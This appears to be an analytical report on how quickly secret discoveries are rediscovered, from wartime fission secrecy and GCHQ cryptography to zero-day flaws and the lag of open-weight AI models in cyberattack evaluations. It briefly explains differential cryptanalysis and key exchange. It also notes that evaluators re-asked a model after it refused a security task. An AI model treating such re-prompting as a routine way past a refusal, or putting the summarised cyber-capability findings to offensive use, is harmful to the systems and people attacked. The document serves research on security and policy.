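Vannevar Bush had warned President Truman in September 1945 that secrecy would work badly. He wrote that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in the details of construction and manufacture, not in the science. If America closed off its science and the Soviet Union spied on it, he argued, the Soviets would learn a great deal and the Americans very little. He added that America could not keep scientific results from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists.

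Historians disagree about what Szilard's campaign achieved. Weart considers the 1939 attempt a disastrous failure that very nearly succeeded, and thinks the 1940 ban came late but was far better than nothing. Wellerstein calls the 1939 campaign a modest success, since physicists in America, Britain and Denmark agreed to keep quiet. He thinks it mattered mainly because it made physicists take secrecy seriously and led to the first system for reviewing their papers. Between 1939 and 1943, voluntary silence grew into military secrecy. Those who started the system expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy never ended.

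Wellerstein's emphasis on institutions is persuasive, but it makes the campaign harder to judge, because lasting secrecy also did harm. In 1941 the chairman of the American uranium committee did not pass on the British report that said a bomb was feasible. An emissary had to come from Britain to find out what had happened to it. Carelessness may explain the delay as well as secrecy does, but one man could not have held up findings published in an open journal.

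### The Nth Country Experiment

After the war, many people thought the bomb depended on a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a sweeping legal category, "restricted data", to protect such knowledge. Some scientists thought this was futile. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to make that point and ended up testing the limits of what the government would let them say.

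In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out to test whether a country with modest resources could design a credible nuclear weapon without secret information. The name of this project, the Nth Country Experiment, refers to the question of which country, the "Nth", would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment.

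The laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only published sources and unclassified help, including the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's expression could give them a hint. The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three calendar years and about three person-years of work. It ended in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test of the finished design.

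Officials treated as unclassified the facts that the physicists had succeeded and that they had used only unclassified sources. Almost everything else is still secret. The physicists named two advantages they had over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research in related fields.

The result is strong evidence that secrecy had not made design impossible for capable people, but weaker evidence about an ordinary group. James Frank, who edited the experiment's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the field. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory and reported possible security leaks there and in the open literature. Censors have removed the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much any leaks helped.

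Nobody built this design, and making a weapon also takes much more than a design on paper. According to an estimate in an appendix to the report, a country would need plants costing about $60 million to make the nuclear material, and another $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. It would also need people with tacit knowledge of engineering and manufacture. The National Security Archive regards access to nuclear material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

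Secrecy about design clearly wasn't what kept most countries from having the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade only six countries had openly tested a bomb, although the physicists had shown that competent people could design one using a library. Treaties and alliances held the number down, as did the scarcity of material.

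### A British secret that others found

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this need. A recipient can publish one number that anyone may use to lock a message, and keep a second number secret to unlock it. Most internet security depends on this idea.

James Ellis, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had assumed like everyone else that a message could not be secure unless the sender and recipient shared a secret key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis says he changed his mind after finding a 1944 report from an American telephone company. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. This showed that a message could be secure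 without a shared key if the recipient helped disguise it. One night in bed, Ellis worked out within minutes that the same must be possible for written messages. He proved it in a secret report in January 1970, but he had no practical method.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers and gives out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the product if they are large enough.

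Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. Suppose they openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. One of them secretly picks 6, calculates 3⁶ = 729, and announces the remainder after division by 17, which is 15. The other secretly picks 7 and announces the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The first then raises 11 to the power of 6 and the second raises 15 to the power of 7. After dividing by 17, both get a remainder of 8, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper knows 3, 17, 15 and 11, but not 6, 7 or 8. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the rest, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method on ordinary computers is fast enough.

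American academics then discovered the same ideas independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea in June 1976 and published the same key-exchange method as Williamson's that November. Ralph Merkle, Hellman's student, had also developed his own public-key ideas. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the system now called RSA in April 1977. Ellis calls the difference between RSA and Cocks's method superficial.

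The general idea stayed secret for six years and five months before outsiders presented it, and Cocks's method for three years and four months. The delay for key exchange is less certain. Williamson wrote his method down in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published it, but Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. The method came after another scheme that Williamson recorded in January 1974, so the delay was less than two years and ten months.

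Researchers outside GCHQ were ahead of it at least once. Merkle and Hellman published a different kind of public-key system in 1977, and Ellis admits that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated it, although the system turned out to be weak.

This is a clearer case of independent rediscovery than fission. Diffie and Hellman didn't know that a secret version existed, so no announcement or suspicious silence could have encouraged them. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that even the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, accepted that they had used no classified material.

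GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that its mathematicians did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's history, which begins with the trouble that keys caused the armed forces. But according to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019), Ellis admitted to Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did."

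GCHQ did not publicly disclose its work until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. By then the methods had been in print for two decades, so the later years of secrecy hid only the fact that GCHQ had discovered them first.

### The NSA and the universities

The NSA regarded the method Diffie and Hellman published as classified, regardless of where they had found it. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' society that published Hellman's work, warning that its authors might be breaking arms export laws. His letter did not mention his employer, but reporters at *Science* found out who it was. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal, but advised against his students speaking at a conference that October because a court case would be harder on them. Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him.

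By then the block was already failing. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, wanted a law restricting research on codes, but it had no chance in Congress. In Stanford Magazine's *Hellman Transcript*, Hellman recalls telling Inman that even a valid law would fail without the researchers' cooperation, because they would give a hundred talks before submitting a paper. Inman then organised a voluntary review of papers before publication. It lasted about a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

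Breit's voluntary scheme had worked in 1940, but his physicists were afraid of Hitler and ran the committee themselves. The cryptographers of 1977 worked in peacetime and thought that banks and ordinary people needed good codes. Keeping quiet would have meant giving up what they believed was the main benefit of their work.

The NSA had more success when it stopped trying to suppress ideas and instead influenced the codes people used. It helped to decide which codes became national standards, and companies rarely sold any others. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for banks and other businesses. The NSA asked for a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and they settled on 56 bits. Removing one bit halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made it 256 times faster to try them all.

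Inman later thought the NSA had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments and others took up the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so less of the traffic it wanted to read became unreadable. The years gained by GCHQ's secrecy were therefore probably worth less to the eavesdroppers than they would have guessed at the time. Inman also said if he were deciding again, he would want to know how soon good codes could protect companies from theft.

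### A method of attack that stayed secret for sixteen years

DES contained a secret that lasted much longer. By 1974, the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking codes. Coppersmith, who had been on the team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) how they had protected DES against it.

Much of DES consists of combining parts of the message with a secret key and looking up the result in tables. The combining operation, written ⊕, compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who does not know the key *k* cannot follow a message *a* through this. But if the attacker encrypts two messages, *a* and *b*, the key cancels out of the difference between them:

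(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the first tables, and some output differences are more likely than others. In one of Coppersmith's examples, 32 pairs of inputs share the same difference, and eight of these pairs produce the same output difference. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two pairs for each. By tracing likely differences through the whole code, the attacker can eventually deduce the key.

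The IBM team chose the tables so that no such pattern would occur in more than one case out of four, and any pattern running through the whole code would have to pass through many tables. The probabilities multiply, so a complete pattern is extremely rare, and the attacker must choose about 160 trillion messages and get the victim's machine to encrypt them for the attack on DES to work.

IBM published DES in full but, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain its choice of tables. An explanation would have revealed the method of attack, which worked against many other codes, and would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries. Many people suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness. Unlike Flyorov, who had interpreted a silence correctly, these critics were wrong about the tables, which were unusually strong. They had better reason to suspect the key, which the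 NSA had persuaded IBM to shorten.

Researchers without access to the secret work discovered parts of differential cryptanalysis in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed with a series of papers, including *Differential cryptanalysis of DES-like cryptosystems* (1991). The delay was about 16 years, several times longer than for public-key cryptography.

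One likely reason is that few people could have made the discovery. National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that knowledge of cryptography in the United States was largely the NSA's province until the 1970s. Open research was therefore new, and the best cipher available to study had been built to resist the attack. Researchers made progress when they turned to a weaker Japanese cipher called FEAL. Its designers at the company NTT presumably did not know about the attack, so they were among those harmed by the secrecy.

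### Bird flu

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin found that versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

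In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a request before. It could not compel the journals, but they held the papers while officials looked for a way to send the full versions to researchers who needed them. The plan was similar to the one Szilard and his friends had sent to Joliot.

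The distribution system was never set up. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, concluded that nobody could create one quickly and that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication. The board met again at the end of March, read revised papers and heard from Kawaoka and Fouchier. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence for his manuscript, which it granted in April. Meyer had similarly tried to treat mathematics as an arms export. *Nature* published in early May and *Science* in late June, a little over four months and six months after the board's request.

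Much of the dispute was about what people already knew. Supporters of publication pointed out that Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and that reviewers, officials and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts. Virologists already knew the techniques, and earlier papers contained many of the relevant findings. Supporters argued that removing the details would not stop an expert but would hamper health workers trying to recognise dangerous viruses in birds.

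Those who wanted to withhold the details replied that scattered findings are less useful than a single tested account that combines them. They also doubted that the details would help much with surveillance, since many affected countries could not analyse samples quickly enough to act on them. Publication could not be undone, whereas the journals could print the withheld details later. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the March meeting had been arranged to favour publication.

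The request could help only against people who could use the details but not work them out themselves, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Nobody knew how many such people there were or whether any of them meant harm.

Six months was too short to develop a new vaccine or improve surveillance. But the American government used the time to write rules for reviewing such experiments. Leading flu researchers also voluntarily paused this work in January 2012 while governments discussed its safety. Their pause lasted a year, longer than either paper's delay.

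### Secrets missing from the record

The table gives the delay from the holder's discovery, except where it says otherwise.

| Secret | Holder | Route of arrival | Delay | What the delay was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Columbia physicists | Independent discovery in Paris | None | Nothing |
| Carbon suits a reactor | Columbia physicists, then the US government | Official release after the war | About 5 years | May have cost Germany a reactor |
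| The atomic bomb | United States and Britain | Soviet research and espionage | 4 years, from test to test | A temporary American monopoly |
| A basic bomb design | US government | Deliberate rediscovery at Livermore | Three person-years of work | Little, without nuclear material |
| Public-key idea | GCHQ | Rediscovery at Stanford | 6 years 5 months | Little that is known |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | GCHQ | Rediscovery at MIT | 3 years 4 months | Little that is known |
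| Key exchange | GCHQ | Rediscovery at Stanford | 3 months to under 3 years | Little that is known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | Rediscovery by academics | About 16 years | An advantage over foreign codes, of unknown size |
| Bird flu details | Authors and journals | Publication by the authors | 4 to 6 months from the board's request | Time to write rules |

The table can include only secrets that someone has rediscovered or released, so we can't average these figures and conclude that secrets last a few years. In cryptography, selective release is close to official policy. Ellis writes that agencies normally reveal a secret only once it is clear that they can gain nothing more by keeping it. GCHQ told the story of its work on public-key cryptography after others had made the technique famous, and Coppersmith explained the design of DES after Biham and Shamir had published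 the attack.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose agencies hold 100 secrets. Half are easy to rediscover, with an arrival rate of 0.3 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.02. The true average delay is about 27 years. After 30 years, outsiders have found nearly all the easy secrets but only 23 of the hard ones. A historian who studies these 73 cases, unaware that the other 27 exist, will find an average delay of six and a half years.

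The record can also make secrets look safer than they were. The 16 years for differential cryptanalysis count only the time until an academic published it. If Soviet codebreakers had found it in 1976, they would have had every reason to keep quiet, and the secret would have protected the United States from its main rival for only two years. Who discovered public-key cryptography first is also uncertain. CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* reports that Inman claimed, without offering evidence, that the NSA had it a decade before Diffie and Hellman. If so, the general idea stayed secret for about ten years instead of six, and GCHQ rediscovered it, unless the NSA had shared the idea with its ally.

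These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody outside the agencies can say which is larger. The public record of the Nth Country Experiment is also incomplete. When the Department of Energy released the reports, it removed the list of published works the three physicists had used, so the public still cannot see which open sources were enough.

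## How often the same discovery is made twice

The waits for rediscovery in the case histories ranged from a few months to 16 years, but those secrets later became famous. Someone with a new secret needs to know the chance that anyone else will find the same thing in a given year. In the Bicron case, the US Supreme Court relied on sociologists who had collected examples of rediscovery, which show only that it happens. To calculate a rate, we also need to count the discoveries that only one person made, and ideally those that could have been made but weren't.

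### The lists and Merton's argument

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. For example, two scientists each predicted the planet Neptune in 1846, and five inventors had a claim to the steamboat. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

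Critics attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. For example, five men can each put a steam engine in a boat and solve quite different problems. This vagueness matters less for blocking dangerous knowledge than for the history of science, because a rival's version only has to do the same job as the secret one.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 paper in which he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One of his examples was the English scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's results were still unknown when he died, and other people later made the same discoveries. His silence worked like an accidental block, which makes him a good example, but a few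 striking matches don't show how often discoveries are repeated. Finding the rate would mean going through all his unpublished results and counting how many of them other people also reached, and when.

Merton was more cautious two years later in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem, but he admitted that nobody knew how many were enough. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He also noted that people had been independently rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for centuries.

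### The Poisson calculation

Derek de Solla Price and Dean Simonton, who both studied science statistically, treated multiple discovery as a matter of chance. Suppose that 100 teams are looking for something and each has a 1% chance of finding it. On average there will be one finder, but there may be none or several. Call the average μ. When many searchers each have a small, independent chance, the probability of exactly *k* finders is close to the Poisson formula:

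P(*k*) = e^−μ μ^*k* / *k*!

Nobody makes the discovery with probability e^−μ, and exactly one team makes it with probability μe^−μ. History records only the discoveries that somebody made, so the share of these with more than one finder is

(1 − e^−μ − μe^−μ) / (1 − e^−μ).

If μ is 1, then e^−μ is 0.368. The numerator is 1 − 0.368 − 0.368 = 0.264 and the denominator is 0.632, so the answer is about 42%.

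Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, nobody makes 368, one team makes another 368, and two or more teams make the remaining 264, which is 42% of the discoveries made. The 1,000 possible discoveries have about 1,000 finders in total, of whom 368 are alone and 632 share their discovery with somebody. A holder who knows only that it has made a discovery should therefore put the probability that somebody else has made it too at 63%, or 1 − e^−μ, rather than 42%.

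The Poisson formula also gives an estimate of μ from a list that contains no single discoveries, because the ratio of triple to double discoveries equals μ/3. A list with 150 doubles and 50 triples would therefore imply that μ is 1 and that the list left out about 300 single discoveries.

This works only if every discovery has about the same μ. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the assumption on Merton's list of 264 cases, Simonton's list of 1,434, a set of 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 from a large collection of journal articles. In all four, discoveries with many finders were more common than they would be under a Poisson distribution. Evidently, some problems attract far more researchers than others.

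Suppose that μ is 0.1 for half of all possible discoveries and 1.9 for the other half. Nearly all the doubles and triples come from the second half, so someone estimating μ from the list would get about 1.9 for all discoveries. But when μ is 0.1, there is a 90% chance that nobody will make a given discovery.

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, as Merton thought, even though his mathematics was wrong. Their evidence for inevitability is weaker. It relies on the disruption index, which measures how often later papers cite a work instead of its sources. If 60 later papers cite only the work, 10 cite both the work and its sources, and 30 cite only the sources, the index is (60 − 10)/100 = 0.5. A high score suggests that the work has replaced what came before it. Li and colleagues count two high-scoring papers as the same discovery if both replaced the same older paper,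 as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's both did with a paper by Kurt Gödel. But two papers can replace the same older paper in different ways.

The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that if one co-discoverer's paper cites the other's, later papers that cite both make the citing paper look like a follow-up. One missing citation can move the score from its minimum to its maximum. The finding that some discoveries are made independently by far more people than others is better supported, because it also appears in the three collections that don't use the index. However, all four collections contain only discoveries that someone has already made, so they cannot show that those not yet made are inevitable.

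### Papers and patents

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count discoveries made independently more than once, in ordinary research as well as in famous cases. The table gives the main results.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Scientists in 1966 whose current project someone else had already completed | 1.2%, or roughly 2.5% over a whole project |
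| Hill and Stein | Proteins whose structure more than one team worked out independently, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | Lasting new terms in evolutionary medicine that several papers introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
| Bikard | Pairs of medical and biological papers that others habitually cite together | One pair for every 2,700 papers |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | Patent disputes over who invented something first, 1998–2014 | About 0.02% of patents |

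The figure for proteins is probably the most reliable, because biologists deposit nearly every finished structure in a shared database and the entry usually stays confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams finished the same work without knowing of each other. Clancy thinks the figure for new terms is too high, because one author may have written several of the papers. He thinks 2% to 3% is plausible there too.

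Bikard designed his algorithm to collect examples, not to estimate a rate. It looks for pairs of papers that others cite side by side in the same brackets. Both papers must have at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing them together must be available in full. Most research never meets these conditions, so dividing his 10,927 pairs by the 29.3 million papers in the database gives a rate that is much too low.

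The patent figure also leaves out many duplicate inventions. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if a rival applied earlier. When two applications claimed the same invention, the Patent Office could open an "interference" case to decide between them. These cases produced only 1,329 decisions in 17 years, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications. But that count excludes any inventors who gave up after hearing about a rival's patent, or who kept their inventions as trade secrets.

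Rejected patent applications provide another way to estimate this. In a large sample of patents, about 14% were used over the following decade to reject someone else's application because the idea was no longer new. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims. Allowing for this, Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents were reinvented within ten years, though he puts little weight on the figure. The count may include applicants who copied the idea, and it would miss inventors who checked the records and never applied.

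The studies disagree partly because they define a repeat differently, and partly because most of them cover only a short time. Once a result is in print, few people try to find it again, so repeats can be counted for only a year or two. If the result is blocked instead, people keep looking for it. If there is a constant 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else will publish an idea, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. The middle of that range, an arrival rate of 0.025 a year, means an expected delay of 40 years. That rate is far lower than the 0.8 a year in the invented example of an AI developer with close rivals.

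However, people rarely try to block average research. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with several independent discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. They also estimated how important each structure would have looked to scientists before they began work, and found that promising proteins attracted many more teams. The most popular group of proteins had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea had a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, which Clancy assumes rather than measures, it would have only a 12% chance of going 20 years without being rediscovered.

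A valuable secret may therefore last only if nobody can see its importance in advance. GCHQ's cryptography was not such a secret, because outsiders were already looking for a better way to share keys.

### Software flaws before AI

Governments have a practical reason to want to know how often different people find the same software flaw. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw can tell the software's maker, which will repair it, or keep quiet and use it for spying. Keeping quiet leaves the software's users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, but the harm to the public is small if rivals rarely do.

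*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND Corporation, used an unusual dataset of more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. All were for "zero-day" flaws, which had no publicly available repair. More than half were still unknown to the public at the time of the study. After a year, somebody else had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile.

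Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the initial discovery. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted a long or short life. The median time to write a working exploit was 22 days.

The 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate and the 6.9-year average life do not fit a single constant rate. At 5.7% a year, a flaw would take about 17 years on average to be rediscovered, whereas an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of exploits stop working each year. One possible reason is that a stockpile contains many older flaws, which have already proved hard to find. An exploit may also stop working for reasons other than rediscovery, such as a routine change to the program.

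Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate by studying flaws in common software. Naked Security reports that the first version, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. It found that other people rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* compared this with RAND's figure of about 6%. The revised version, published that October, gave an overall rate of 12.7%, with individual rates ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

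The two teams studied different flaws. RAND's came from a private collection of exploits, and skilled researchers would have had little reason to keep flaws that were easy to find. The Harvard team studied flaws in popular products, which many people search, some hoping for a reward from the maker. The two rates could therefore have differed even if both teams had counted perfectly.

The chance of rediscovery probably also depends on timing. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. For Chrome, about 6.5% of all flaws had a second finder in that month. If that pace had continued, the figure after a year would have been 55%, not 10.8%. Rediscovery may have slowed because the easy flaws went first, or because repairs left nothing to rediscover. If repairs were the main reason, a flaw that an agency keeps secret is more likely to be rediscovered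 than the overall rate suggests, because nobody is repairing it.

Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws secret for five years. If others rediscover 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, about 75 will still be secret at the end, compared with about 51 if the rate is 12.7%. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held, and concluded that rediscovery of American secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-day flaws that people detected in use each year. That upper limit depended on a guess about the NSA's collection and on rates that the team later revised downwards.

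As with differential cryptanalysis, an enemy may have found the same flaw and kept quiet, and Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that somebody disclosed. Their 5.7% may therefore be a reasonable estimate of how often the public benefits from someone else's discovery, but much too low for how often an enemy finds the flaw.

### When machines do the searching

Both studies cover a period when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD suggests that some flaws had lasted because of the limits of human searchers. If AI systems made the search ten times as intensive, and each additional search had the same independent chance of success, RAND's annual rediscovery rate of 5.7% would rise to 44%.

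AI searches for software flaws may not be independent. A thousand copies of one model are likely to find and miss the same flaws. Models from rival developers were probably trained on much of the same public code, so their findings may overlap more than those of two human experts with different training. A flaw that an AI developer keeps secret is therefore more likely to be rediscovered than estimates based on independent human searchers would suggest, because another leading model can probably find it too.

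A direct test would give two systems the same program and count the flaws that both report. Suppose each finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same. Each system found half of the other's flaws, so if the searches were independent, each probably found half of all the flaws, and the program contains about 200. If only 10 are the same, it contains about 1,000. A low rate of rediscovery can therefore mean that flaws are plentiful, and then repairing the few that one system has found does little to stop an attacker who has a different system.

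However, this method underestimates how many flaws remain if both systems tend to find the same easy ones. Both could find the same fifty flaws and miss hundreds of harder ones that neither is able to find. The test should use systems from different developers, and preferably human experts too. It should also record when each party found each flaw, because defenders need to know how many weeks they have.

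### Searchers, shared knowledge and news of success

The rate depends first on how many people are looking. Cutting the 100 teams in the Poisson example to 25 would raise the chance that nobody succeeds from 37% to 78%. Merton used similar reasoning to argue that governments should not always cut "wasteful duplication" in research, because paying only one team to work on a hard problem may leave it unsolved. He also thought that a scientist of genius did the work of many others. On this view, a secret that came from one exceptional person should last longer than one from an ordinary team, unless many ordinary teams are looking for the same discovery.

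Duplicate discovery also depends on shared tools and earlier results. According to Clancy, when the First World War divided European and American science, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. The two sides then worked on increasingly different subjects instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. American and Soviet mathematics also developed separately during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

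This is encouraging for a developer that keeps both its methods and its results secret, but only if its rivals cannot get similar methods elsewhere. AI companies hire from each other and read much of the same published research, so they are much less isolated from each other than mathematicians on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain were.

News of someone else's success can make others less likely or more likely to repeat the work. When the American Patent Office began publishing applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. Inventors who could read the answer had no reason to look for it. An announcement that withholds the answer, like Anthropic's in April 2026, encourages rivals to find it themselves.

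## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities reach other developers and open models

The spread of AI capabilities is easier to track than the rediscovery of secrets, which historians learn about only if whoever rediscovers them reports it. Evaluators can give every new model the same test and record how long it takes for a model that anyone can download to match a closed one. This delay is called the open-weight lag. Several groups have measured it for computer security, and their figures for 2026 range from under four months to more than seven.

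### How to compute a lag

The simplest method is to find the best closed model that an open-weight model matches or beats on a test, then count the months between their releases. In an invented example, closed models score 40% in January, 55% in April and 70% in July, and an open model scores 56% in October. The open model beats the April model, so the lag is six months. If it had scored 54%, it would have beaten only the January model, and the lag would have been nine months. When there are few closed models to compare, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months.

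Fitting a trend avoids these jumps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts models on a common scale with a statistical approach similar to one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) explains that 400 extra points on this scale multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance on a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. A lag then follows from a division:

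lag = gap in points / points that the best closed models gain per month.

If open models are 200 points behind and the best closed models gain 50 points a month, the lag is four months. If the closed models speed up to 100 points a month and the open models are still 200 points behind in ability, the lag falls to two months.

AI progress in computer security sped up. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. An open model that completes tasks half as long as the leading model's is eight months behind at the older pace and less than five months behind at the newer one.

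The lag also depends on which tasks the evaluators choose. CFG's *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which found lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. If a test is too easy, open and closed models both score close to 100% and the lag seems to disappear. Measuring from release dates can also understate how long open developers took to catch up, since a developer may use a closed model internally for months before announcing it.

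### AISI's measurements of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in computer security. It used 70 short tasks, each of which tests a skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 called for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens in each. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

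The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. At all four levels of difficulty, it performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI also ran The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at security even when it was new. That implies DeepSeek V4-Pro lags by more than seven months on this test, although AISI's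 overall figure for both models is four to seven months.

AISI regards the network test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer simulations than short tasks. The test also doesn't show whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

The open models were much cheaper than the Opus models. A full network attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different.

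AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It also warns that the results apply only to computer security. Safeguards made little difference. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

For open models that came out between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The later fall to four to seven months may reflect faster improvement in closed models rather than open developers coming closer in ability. A lag of six to ten months is 0.75 to 1.25 doublings if capabilities double every eight months, while a lag of four to seven months is 0.85 to 1.5 doublings if they double every 4.7 months. On this rough calculation, open models were at least as far behind as before. Defenders still have less time, because their repairs take as long as they used to.

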